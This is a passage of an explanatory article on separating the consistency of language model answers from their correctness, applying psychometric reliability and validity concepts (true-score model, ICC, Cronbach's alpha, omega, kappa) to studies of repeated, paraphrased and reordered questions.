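# Measuring the consistency of language model answers separately from their correctness

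## Reliability, validity and correct answers

A language model usually chooses each piece of its text with some randomness, so it can give two different answers to the same question. *Consistency* is the degree to which a model's answers stay the same across repeats of a question, whether the repeats are identical or changed in ways that shouldn't matter. *Correctness*, or accuracy, is the share of a model's answers that match an answer key. In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities and traits, psychologists have long distinguished between two related ideas, *reliability* and *validity*, and researchers who evaluate AI systems now borrow tools from the field.

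A model can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 100 meters away: should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put this question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no other instructions, at a randomness setting high enough to let the answers vary. The model never recommended driving. (Twenty failures don't quite prove "always". A model with a 14% chance of getting it right would still fail twenty times running about one time in twenty.)

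In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich ran a larger version on the models of early 2026, with ten identical calls per model and a forced choice between the two answers. Five models chose "drive", the correct answer, all ten times, 33 chose "walk" all ten times, and 15 gave mixed answers. The 38 perfectly consistent models included both Claude Opus 4.6, which was always right, and the Llama models, which were never right, so consistency alone could not distinguish them.

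Newer models may well solve this puzzle correctly, but they still repeat errors on other material. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, OpenAI's Astra gave the same label across repeated conditions for 28 of 30 targets, and six of those 28 labels were wrong.

Three models can also be equally consistent on one prompt and give very different answers. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each model ten times for a top-20 list from a borderline range. The study compared lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Every model scored a perfect 1.00 against its own earlier lists. Against the list that a standard statistical procedure produces from the same table, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14, Gemini 3 scored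 1.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00. If both lists held twenty genes, 0.14 means about five in common. The study used a single dataset, so it gives little evidence of how often such gaps occur.

### The true-score model

Classical test theory, the early-twentieth-century foundation of psychometrics, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Individual Psychometrics' *Reliability* explains T through a thought experiment. Measure a person, rewind time so that they have neither learned anything nor grown tired, measure again with the same test, and keep going. The average of all those measurements is the true score. With people this is a useful fiction. With a language model it is very nearly a procedure, since each call can start fresh with no memory of the last, and Wunderlich's calls did. (Only nearly, because a provider can change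 the model behind an interface between one call and the next.)

The "true" score, T, is the average result this instrument gives, flaws included, so it can be wrong. *Random error* averages out over repeats and is part of E. *Systematic error*, or bias, recurs in the same direction, so it doesn't average out and is part of T. Under Jo's bare prompt, Sonnet 4.5's true score on the car wash question is zero or close to it.

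Wrong answers can show whether a model's errors are random or systematic. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models that read images on following a colored path, where the answer is a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of a model both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. Independent random errors would almost never match, because so many sequences are possible.

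Because random error has nothing to do with the true score, the variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between the things measured:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Wunderlich's counts are enough to calculate a reliability coefficient. If each call scores 1 for "drive" and 0 for "walk", the 530 calls include 106 ones, or 20%, so the variance of a single call's score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Variation between runs of the same model accounts for about 0.054 of that (after correcting for having only ten runs per model), which leaves 0.106 for real differences between models. The reliability of a single call is therefore about 0.66. Averaging ten calls per model divides the error variance by ten and raises the reliability to about 0.95.

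Reliability and consistency are different quantities, although people use the words interchangeably. Among only the 33 models that always chose "walk", consistency is perfect, but the models don't differ from one another, so Var(T) and Var(X) are both zero and the reliability ratio is undefined. Consistency can be measured from one model's repeated answers, but reliability requires a group whose members differ.

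Bias that is the same for every model doesn't affect reliability, but bias that differs between models can raise it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of the textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2026), *AI Measurement Science*, gives the usual example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. That bias is the same for every object, so it drops out of the variance. For bias that differs between models, the companion chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark built from a tutorial website that some of the models had in their training data. Those models score high every time because they memorized the solutions. Their advantage is stable, so it counts as true-score variance and raises reliability, unless it happens to offset real differences in skill.

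### Correct answers and correct scores

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the interpretation placed on it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, take this view from the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. On this view, validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same score can be valid for one claim and not for another. In their example, solving 15 of 20 International Math Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

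The psychometrician Denny Borsboom treats validity as a property of the test rather than of an interpretation of its scores. He considers a test valid if the attribute exists and differences in it *cause* the differences in scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter adopts his condition as its definition of validity and treats gathering evidence for an interpretation as the way to check whether the condition holds. The memorized coding benchmark is invalid under both Borsboom's definition and the interpretation-based one.

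Whether a score is valid doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. If a model fails a sound mathematics test every time, its low score is valid evidence that it can't do this mathematics. A correct answer, meanwhile, can be worthless as evidence of an ability. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, answered "drive" when Wunderlich first asked it, on the ground that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. The answer matches the key, but it is no evidence that the model took into account where the car was. On the ten repeats, Sonar made the same argument about food production but answered "walk" every time.

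A score can also be recorded wrongly. Jo's first automatic scorer looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any response that discussed both as ambiguous, which gave every version of the prompt a pass rate of 0%. That figure was correct for the bare prompt, but only by luck. With a better scorer, the version with the fullest instructions passed 20 times out of 20. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied models that work through a task in several steps. Its text matching marked 52 of 61 consistent cases on hard questions as wrong, but roughly 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words. Researchers therefore need to check the marking before they count answers as "consistently wrong".

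*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only about half came with a justification of their validity (whether they measure what their builders claim). Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models.

### Whose reliability?

Evaluators must specify what they are assessing before they can say whether it is reliable. In psychometrics, *persons* take the test and *items* are the questions on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* applies this to AI as a table with one row per system and one column per question. Evaluators commonly ask about the reliability of a model's answers, of the verdicts of a model judge (a language model that grades or compares other models' answers), or of a benchmark that ranks many models. The roles of person and item switch between these uses.

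| What may be unreliable | The "person" | The "item" | Consistent but wrong would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's answers | The model, with its prompt and any software around it | The question | The same wrong answer on every repeat |
| A model judge's verdicts | The answer, or pair of answers, under judgment | One reading by a judge: a repeat, or another judge | The same undeserved verdict on every reading |
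| A benchmark's ordering of models | Each of the many models | Each question in the benchmark | The same order every time, for a reason other than the ability in the benchmark's name |

The judge's row is the one that confuses people, because a judge is also a language model. When it grades, however, it is part of the measuring instrument, and the differences that matter are those between the answers it reads. A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first is perfectly consistent as long as the order stays the same.

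Reliability in one row doesn't carry over to another. In a simulation from the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on reliability, a single right-or-wrong response had a reliability near 0.09 as a measure of how good a model is, but benchmarks of a hundred questions rank models stably because the noise averages out. Conversely, models whose answers never change can be impossible to rank reliably if they are about equally good and a different set of questions would change their order.

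Applying psychometrics to language models also requires deciding what counts as a "person". *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes psychometrics as measuring differences between individuals and interpreting a raw score by comparing it with the scores of a representative group. A language model could be one individual. But the same model can behave like several individuals under different prompts, so one could instead treat it as a population, with each prompted variant as a member.

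The same data can show a model contradicting itself or answering with perfect reliability, depending on what counts as a respondent. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question with a template that makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result in turn. The model was right 100 times out of 100 with the template alone, but 0 times out of 20 with the same template inside a longer prompt from a commercial product. If Sonnet 4.6 is treated as one respondent, the surrounding prompt is a nuisance factor that shouldn't matter, so the two conditions are repeats and the model contradicts itself. If the two prompted variants are treated as separate respondents, each is perfectly consistent, all the variance lies between them, and the reliability is 1.

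Whether variation between prompts counts as error depends on the claim being made. A company that ships one fixed prompt can reasonably treat that variant as its respondent. Anyone who says that "Sonnet 4.6 understands the car wash problem", without specifying a prompt, has to count the variation as error.

Mixing the two views produces misleading comparisons. Wunderlich also had the question put to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% said "drive", and he concludes that GPT-5, with seven right out of ten, answered about as reliably as the average human. But the 71.5% reflects disagreement between people, and the survey doesn't show whether any of them would change their answer if asked again. GPT-5's seven out of ten reflects a single model giving different answers to the same question.

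### The square-root limit

Reliability puts a ceiling on one common kind of validity evidence, the correlation between a score and some outside criterion Y, such as expert ratings of the same models. The ceiling follows from X = T + E in a few steps:

1. The covariance of X with Y is the covariance of T with Y plus the covariance of E with Y.
2. If the error is random it has nothing to do with Y, so the second term is zero.
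3. Dividing by the standard deviations gives corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability.
4. No correlation exceeds 1, so corr(X, Y) can't exceed √reliability.

A score with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate at most 0.80 with any criterion. The limit is about 0.81 for a single car wash call, which has a reliability of 0.66, and about 0.98 for the average of ten calls. If the criterion is noisy too, the limit drops to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so two measures with reliabilities of 0.64 can correlate at most 0.64. These limits assume that the errors in the two measures are uncorrelated (step 2). If one judge model grades both the benchmark and the criterion, its errors can affect both scores and push the observed correlation above the limit, making it meaningless.

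High reliability, by contrast, does not guarantee any validity. A correlation of 0.80 with a criterion implies a reliability of at least 0.64, but even a reliability of 1 is compatible with no correlation, because corr(T, Y) in step 3 can be zero. For example, if we score every model by the number of letters in its name, the scores will be the same on every occasion but useless for nearly every purpose.

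### Measuring consistency without an answer key

Everything else here depends on whether anyone can assess consistency without knowing the right answers, and on what follows if they can.

These reliability figures don't depend on which answers are correct. The 0.66 was calculated by scoring "drive" as 1 and "walk" as 0. Swapping the two scores would still give 0.66, because it wouldn't change any of the variances. Riasat's perfect scores of 1.00 came from comparing each model's lists with one another, not with the reference list.

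If a question has one right answer, inconsistency limits accuracy, because a model can't be right more often than it gives its most common answer. Kimi K2.5 split five and five on the car wash question, so it was wrong at least half the time, whichever answer is right. A perfectly consistent model can score anywhere from 0% to 100% on a set of questions, though on any single question it is either always right or always wrong. Only experiments can show whether consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones.

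## Choosing what to vary between repeats

Readers cannot interpret a consistency figure without knowing what changed between the repeats. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models on the same benchmarks under three kinds of change: five random seeds, reordered answer options and ten differently worded prompts. Its consistency rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match. (If four of five answers agree, six of the ten pairs match, so the rate is 60%.) On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, the small model Qwen2-7B had a consistency rate of 92.5% across seeds, 65.9% across option orders and 49.1% across prompts. Its average accuracy stayed between 41% and 45% under all three kinds of change.

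Psychologists also choose what to vary when they test people repeatedly, and they distinguish forms of reliability by what changes between measurements. Most of the changes that evaluators make to a language model's questions roughly correspond to one of these forms.

| What changes | Closest form in psychometrics | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the random seed | Test-retest reliability with no time between tests | Randomness in how the model generates text | Any dependence on wording, layout or date |
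| Wording | Parallel forms of a single question | Answers that depend on phrasing | Errors that occur under every phrasing |
| Order or labels of the options | Parallel forms with shuffled options | A preference for a position or letter | Errors about the content of the options |
| Direction of the question | Reverse-keyed items | The same answer to everything | Wrong answers that flip correctly with the question |
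| The questions themselves | Alternative forms of a test | Scores that depend on one set of questions | Changes in individual answers |
| Date or model version | Test-retest reliability over an interval | Drift and the effects of updates | The cause of the change |

### Identical reruns, seeds and temperature

*Temperature* controls how random a model's output is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next piece of text, and at higher values it draws from several candidates. The *seed* is the number that starts the random draws. Changing the seed makes a rerun a real repeat, because reusing the same seed can replay the same draws.

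Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently at their best temperature. Three medium models, with 50 to 80 billion, reached 96% to 99% on a general-knowledge benchmark, MMLU-Redux. (The study speaks of 26 models, but its tables list 18 different ones, eight of which appear on both of its benchmarks.)

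The study treats a standard of nine out of ten as equivalent to a 99% rate, but a model that gives its most common answer on only 90% of calls would still meet that standard about 74% of the time.

Many of the consistent answers were wrong. Mixtral-8x7B was consistent on 99% of MMLU-Redux questions at temperature 0.3, and right on 71% of those. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the medical model BioMistral-7B was consistent on 75% of questions and right on 34% of those. Another medical model, medllama3-v20, was consistent on 96% and right on 75% of those.

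Models answer less consistently at high temperatures, so the set of questions they answer consistently can change with the temperature. On MMLU-Redux, Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of questions at temperature 0.3 and on 11% at temperature 1.0, while the accuracy of its consistent answers rose from 81% to 94%. Presumably it stayed consistent only on the questions that were easiest for it. On MedQA, however, BioMistral's consistent answers became less accurate as the temperature rose.

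Llama1-7B was consistent on 20% of the MedQA questions and right on none of them. The questions have five options, so even a model that always chose "A" would get about a fifth right. The scorer most likely counted repeated unusable output as a repeated answer, in which case the 20% doesn't measure the consistency of answers.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, ran larger models five times on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The six frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of questions. Ku concludes that when these models are wrong, they typically repeat the wrong answer in all five runs. GPT-5's figures don't fit this conclusion well, because a majority vote over the five runs corrected 18 of its roughly 28 wrong first answers.

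Reruns can also agree for reasons unrelated to the model. A commercial service may cache a response and return it whenever the same request arrives, in which case ten repeats produce ten copies of one answer. Pinhanez and colleagues used open models partly for this reason. Long responses that match word for word at a high temperature are a warning sign of caching.

Getting the same answer every time at temperature 0 does not show that a model is reliable. If the model gives one option a probability of 51% and another 49%, it will always return the first at temperature 0, barring small computational differences. The two probabilities are still nearly equal, so a trivial change to the prompt can reverse the answer.

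*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) shows how much results can still vary at temperature 0. Twelve open models answered the same 3,679 four-option questions at temperature 0 under 26 test setups, which differed in option order, prompt format and scoring method. Across these setups, gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%. The models averaged 75% under the reference setup, but only 60% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right under every option order. The same requirement gave an average of 40% across prompt formats and 31% across scoring methods.

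The scoring method had the largest effect, although Parupudi tried more option orders than scoring methods. One method reads the answer from the model's generated text. The other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option and picks the highest. Parupudi considers all 26 setups equally defensible, but the probability method doesn't require the model to state an answer. Some of the 31%-to-89% range therefore comes from the difference between the two scoring methods, and a user who only sees generated text would not encounter that part.

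### Paraphrase

A paraphrase is a good repeat only if it keeps the task and the right answer the same. The *SCORE* abstract reports that paraphrased prompts moved accuracy on MMLU-Pro by up to 10%. The results section gives a wider range, from 1.3 to 15.2 percentage points depending on the model, even after excluding one prompt that sharply lowered every model's accuracy.

That prompt told the model to reply with a single letter, while several of the others told it to think step by step. These instructions differ in more than wording, because a model that must answer at once can't reason first. Ku gave a similar letter-only instruction to models that reason before they write their answer, and it made almost no difference. GPT-5 scored 98.6% with it and 98.8% with a minimal prompt. This suggests that the drop in *SCORE* came from suppressing the reasoning, though the two studies used different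 models and questions.

Smaller differences in meaning are harder to spot. In the gene-selection experiment, Riasat also compared two similar wordings of the request. Each gave highly stable results by itself, but the two wordings produced different outputs. However, they differed slightly in emphasis, as Riasat acknowledges, so the models may have been responding correctly to a different request.

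Evaluators can screen paraphrases before using them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) did this for scenarios in which a model must decide whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object. Each rewrite had to keep the setting, the numbers, the physical details and the order of the options, and could not add hazards or moral rules. Two judges checked each rewrite, and either could reject it. The researchers didn't repair rejected rewrites, and they didn't use the tested models' answers to choose rewrites, which would have let them favor those that left the answers unchanged. On 262 matched prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their overall choices, though individual answers may have changed in both directions and canceled out.

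The wording of the answer options also affects scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased the options and scored each by its most probable version, which reduced the gaps between a model's scores in different languages. The pattern was the same with paraphrases from two other models, so it didn't depend on one model's writing style. The gaps also shrank in open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, so size alone hadn't removed the sensitivity to phrasing.

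### Order and labels of the options

When the options are reordered between repeats, the evaluator has to compare the content of the answers, because the letters no longer mean the same thing. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which the small model Phi-3-mini was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered "A" under all four orderings, so it chose the same letter every time but gave four different answers, of which only "heat" was right. When "heat" was in position B, the model gave A a probability of 56% and B 44%, but the answer "A" alone doesn't show how close the choice was.

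Nalbandyan and colleagues designed their reordering test to expose such preferences. They placed every correct answer in the same position, ran the whole benchmark, and repeated this for other positions. A model that favors one letter does well when that letter is correct and badly in the other runs. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from standardized exams, the abstract reports differences of up to 6.1%. In the detailed results, the difference for most models was between 2 and 7.5 percentage points, but Mistral Nemo 12B's score ranged from 35.9% to 65.1%.

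Accuracy can hide changes in the answers. When Ku shuffled the options, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 only went from 56.7% to 57.5%. But 308 of its 1,037 answers changed between right and wrong, with 150 becoming wrong and 158 becoming right. Many of these changes might have happened without shuffling, because the model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions when the options stayed in place.

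A reordering test therefore needs identical reruns as a baseline. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) includes both for a model that picks a winner from pairs of statements. Replaying 493 identical requests changed the winner in 1.4% of cases, while reversing the order of the pair changed it in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. Most of those reversals, then, came from the order. (The same swap is a basic check on a model judge.)

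Changing the labels can even reverse the direction of a model's errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models as content moderators and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On an ethics benchmark, Gemma-2-9B first flagged 26% of acceptable content and missed 6% of the content it should have flagged. After the swap, those rates were 4% and 46%. An evaluator who used only one labeling would have reported a stable bias and recommended the wrong correction half the time.

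Option order affects frontier models much less than small ones, but it still affects them. In Ku's experiment, shuffling the options switched answers between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. The frontier models date from 2025 and had close to perfect scores, which leaves little room for any bias to show. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%.

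The effect does appear on harder material. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, found that some frontier models are still sensitive to option order. On one small benchmark, M-ARC, Grok 4's score varied considerably when the options were shuffled, and extra runs with a fixed order indicated that randomness alone didn't explain the variation. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the answer options from legal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored the last option, even when the researchers changed the labels.

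Option order has less effect when the model has a full question to answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomized the order of five options in crisis scenarios, and Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had no preference for that position. With 29,580 answers, the difference is statistically unmistakable but small. Position seems to matter mainly when the content leaves a model undecided, so a test on easy questions will make the model look more consistent than it is on other questions.

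### Negated and reversed questions

A model that answers "yes" to every question passes every test described so far. Psychologists call this habit acquiescence in people and detect it with reverse-keyed items. For example, someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" shouldn't also agree with "I dislike parties".

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023), Shu, Zhang and colleagues asked language models whether they agreed with 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires, at temperature 0. Most of the 15 models compared scored above 70% for consistency when "Yes or No" in the prompt was changed to "No or Yes". When the researchers reversed the meaning of the statement, so that a consistent model should reverse its answer, ten of the 15 scored near or below the 50% expected from random answers.

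BLOOMZ-1B1, a small model, shows why the order test was so easy to pass: it gave much the same answer whatever the prompt. A little algebra makes the point general. Suppose a model says "yes" to a share *p* of prompts without regard to their content. Then:

- two versions that should get the same answer do so with probability p² + (1 − p)²
- two versions that should get opposite answers do so with probability 2p(1 − p)

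If a model answers at random, with the same chance of saying "yes" whatever the question, its consistency scores on order and negation should add up to 100%. For example, a model that says "yes" 90% of the time would score 82% on order and 18% on negation. The two scores must add up to well over 100% to be evidence that negating the question affects the answer as it should.

Even then, the model may be reacting to the word "not". Shu and colleagues therefore also reversed statements without using a negating word, and every model did worse on these. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL reached 60% on all four of the study's consistency checks. These models are now old, so the scores are history, but the design still works. (Whether steadier questionnaire answers would amount to a stable trait is a separate problem.)

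Evaluators can also reverse a rating scale between repeats. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) has models rate the sentiment of a text from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", then runs the test again with the numbers reversed. The test catches a model that always answers 4, but it misses one that always answers 3, because 3 means "neutral" on both scales. Evaluators should therefore also check how often each rating appears.

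### Alternative forms, later dates and new versions

An alternative form is a different set of questions intended to measure the same ability. Because the questions are new, the comparison is between scores rather than individual answers. Shu and colleagues similarly distinguish their method, which asks one question in several ways, from the traditional psychometric coefficients that compare answers across different questions.

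Ku's law school data include two such forms, the 1,037 older questions and a 77-question test released after all the models' training data ended. Seven of the eight models had scores on the two forms that were within three points of each other. The eighth, a small model, scored 63.2% on the older questions and 53.2% on the new test. With only 77 questions, a gap that size could easily be chance, but memorization of the older questions would also produce it. That is a good reason to use a form the models can't have seen.

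Rankings can change even when scores are similar. Kimi K2 Thinking came first on the short test, with a perfect score, and fifth on the long one. The leading models' scores were so close that one or two questions determined their order.

Repeating the same test at a later date most closely resembles ordinary test-retest reliability. But if the provider has updated the model in the meantime, the evaluator is testing a different model. Comparing the two versions' consistency rates won't reveal how much the answers have changed. In *SCORE*, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B had nearly the same consistency rates across prompts on MMLU-Pro, 70.8% and 72.0%, but the newer version was 6.6 points more accurate, so many of its answers must have been different. To measure stability between versions, the evaluator has to compare each old answer with the new answer to the same question.

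Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, so any change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow calls for a retest of whatever it affects. A retest is much easier to interpret if the evaluator recorded the model version and ran same-day repeats the first time. For example, if 5% of answers change between repeats an hour apart, a 5% change after a month is not evidence of drift.

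### Comparing free-text answers

Multiple-choice answers can be compared directly, but free text needs a rule for deciding when two responses are the same. The simplest rule is to extract a short final answer from each response and compare those. For mathematics problems, Nalbandyan and colleagues used software that checks whether two expressions are algebraically equivalent, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as one answer. When only one feature of the response matters, such as whether the model refused, it can be enough to label each response for that feature and compare the labels.

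Longer answers require a measure of similarity. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, so they can give high scores to contradictory answers such as "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe." BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. *Semantic entropy* groups responses that imply one another and measures how spread out the responses are across the groups. It is zero if all the responses mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more.

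Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, compared such measures with the judgments of 2,976 people. They generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts, using three small open models. Half the prompts were questions about a short story and half came from real conversations with chatbots. Each participant rated five pairs of responses for similarity in meaning on a six-point scale. For each pair, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. A prompt's consistency was the average similarity over all pairs of its responses.

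For individual pairs, the automatic measures had correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with the human ratings, using Spearman's rho, which compares only the order of the scores. For whole responses and prompts, the Universal Sentence Encoder did best of the existing measures, at about 0.80. A combination of 16 statistics calculated from the models' word probabilities did about as well, at 0.82, and didn't need repeated responses once fitted to human ratings.

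The measures worked less well on real conversations. For Llama's responses, the Universal Sentence Encoder's correlation with people's ratings was 0.91 on the story questions but 0.70 on the chatbot prompts. The human baseline is also imperfect, since raters agreed only moderately even after Wu and colleagues removed the extreme ratings.

A high rank correlation with human ratings also doesn't establish a cutoff above which two answers count as the same. An automatic measure could rank every pair in the same order as people do and still score two responses 0.9 when people consider them contradictory. Before reporting that a model's free-text answers are, say, 90% consistent, an evaluator needs to have people rate a sample of answers to the same kind of prompt and use those ratings to set the cutoff.

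## Calculating reliability and agreement

After the repeated runs, an evaluator has to summarize the results with a coefficient. The right coefficient depends partly on the data, because scores out of 100, ratings from 1 to 5 and labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" need different formulas. It also depends on the claim the results are meant to support. If every model scores two points higher on a rerun, a comparison between models still holds, but a claim that one of them scores below 90 may not.

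| Data | Coefficient | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores from several runs or judges, for comparing models | ICC for consistency | Equal steps on the scale mean equal differences |
| The same scores, when their level matters | ICC for absolute agreement | The runs or judges are typical of future ones |
| Scores on many questions from a single run | Cronbach's alpha | Every question reflects the ability equally strongly |
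| The same, when some questions separate models better than others | McDonald's omega | One ability underlies all the questions |
| Unordered labels from two runs or judges | Cohen's kappa | Both label the same items |
| Ordered ratings from two runs or judges | Weighted kappa | The evaluator decides how much near misses count |
| Unordered labels from three or more judges | Fleiss's kappa | Every item has the same number of labels |
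| Labels or ratings with some missing | Krippendorff's alpha | The measure of distance suits the scale |
| Rankings | Rank-based coefficients, such as Kendall's tau | Only the order matters |

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies the reliability ratio to numerical scores. Suppose *n* models each take the same test *k* times. Their scores vary because the models differ, because some runs give every model a higher score, and because of leftover noise. The two main forms of the ICC differ in whether they count the variation between runs as error:

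- consistency = Var(model) / (Var(model) + Var(noise))
- absolute agreement = Var(model) / (Var(model) + Var(run) + Var(noise))

All three variances come from a table with one row per model and one column per run:

1. For Var(noise), subtract from each score its row average and its column average, and add back the overall average. Square what remains, add up the squares and divide by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1).
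2. For Var(run), take the variance of the column averages and subtract Var(noise)/*n*.
3. For Var(model), take the variance of the row averages and subtract Var(noise)/*k*.

For example, four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90, and each gains 2 points on each of two reruns, so the weakest model scores 60, 62 and 64. The row averages are 62, 72, 82 and 92, with a variance of 166.7. The column averages are 75, 77 and 79, with a variance of 4. The noise variance is 0. The ICC for consistency is 166.7 / 166.7 = 1.00, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 166.7 / 170.7 = 0.98.

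If the four models instead start at 90, 91, 92 and 93 and drift in the same way, the variance between models is only 1.67. The ICC for absolute agreement then falls to 1.67 / 5.67 = 0.29, while the ICC for consistency stays at 1.00.

Papers usually write the consistency form as ICC(3,1) and the absolute agreement form as ICC(2,1). A *k* in place of the final 1 means the coefficient describes the average of *k* runs. A one-way form, ICC(1,1), combines differences between runs with noise. It suits data in which run 3 of one model has nothing in common with run 3 of another. The 0.66 calculated earlier for a single car wash call is a one-way ICC. For the four close models, the one-way ICC is 0.08. The same twelve scores can therefore give an ICC of 1.00, 0.29 or 0.08, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the form.

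### The same test with different models

The two examples used the same test and had the same drift, and differed only in the spread of the models. A reliability coefficient therefore depends on the group of models as well as the test, and a coefficient from one group can be badly wrong for another.

The ICC is also easy to inflate. Adding a fifth model that scores 20 to the four models with similar scores raises the ICC for absolute agreement from 0.29 to above 0.99, although the original four models' scores are no more stable than before.

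The same thing happens on real benchmarks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyzed about 350,000 grades that nine model judges gave to the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in grades across all systems and 2.8% among only the current frontier models. On a set of questions that Anand selected because systems differed on them, the share fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. It stayed much higher on Arena-Hard, another public set, at 19.2% for all systems and 15.7% for the frontier models, though Anand used only 17 of its questions.

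Reliability also depends on what counts as one member of the population. About 56% of the MT-Bench variance between systems came from giving the same model different prompts. When Anand compared models instead of model-and-prompt combinations, the highest reliability a single judge could reach fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

A benchmark can have a high overall coefficient and still fail to separate the best models. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a question a model almost always answers correctly provides little information about how good that model is. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, the benchmark can't rank them reliably, but the weaker models in the sample keep the overall coefficient high.

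### Cronbach's alpha and McDonald's omega

An evaluator who has run a benchmark only once can still estimate its reliability by using its questions as the repeats. For a benchmark of *M* questions,

Cronbach's alpha = M / (M − 1) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total score)

If models' scores on different questions are uncorrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the question variances and alpha is 0. If models that do well on one question tend to do well on the others, the variance of the total score exceeds that sum and alpha rises toward 1.

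Alpha is based on the assumptions that every question reflects the underlying ability equally strongly and that errors on different questions are independent. It comes out too low when some questions reflect the ability more strongly than others, and it can come out too high when errors are related, as they may be if ten questions concern the same passage. Because the data come from a single run, anything that affected a model throughout that run contributes to alpha as if it were a real difference between models. For example, a badly chosen prompt that lowered one model's score by five points on every topic would look like lower ability.

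McDonald's omega lets the questions differ in strength. It assumes that one ability, with a variance of 1, underlies all the questions. Each question has a *loading*, which is how strongly its score depends on the ability, and some leftover variance of its own:

omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of leftover variances)

Suppose four questions each have a variance of 1, two with loadings of 0.9 and two with loadings of 0.3. The loadings add up to 2.4, which is 5.76 when squared, and the leftover variances add up to 2.2. Omega is therefore 5.76 / (5.76 + 2.2) = 0.72, while alpha for the same questions is 0.66. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends omega for AI benchmarks because typically only a few questions still separate the leading models. Omega is difficult to use in practice because estimating a loading for each question requires results from many models.

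Neither coefficient shows that the questions measure only one thing. A variant called hierarchical omega estimates how much of the variance comes from a single general ability rather than from narrower skills that only some questions share.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Labels need a different approach, because two runs can agree often just by using the same label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two runs or judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random, in its own usual proportions, then

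kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

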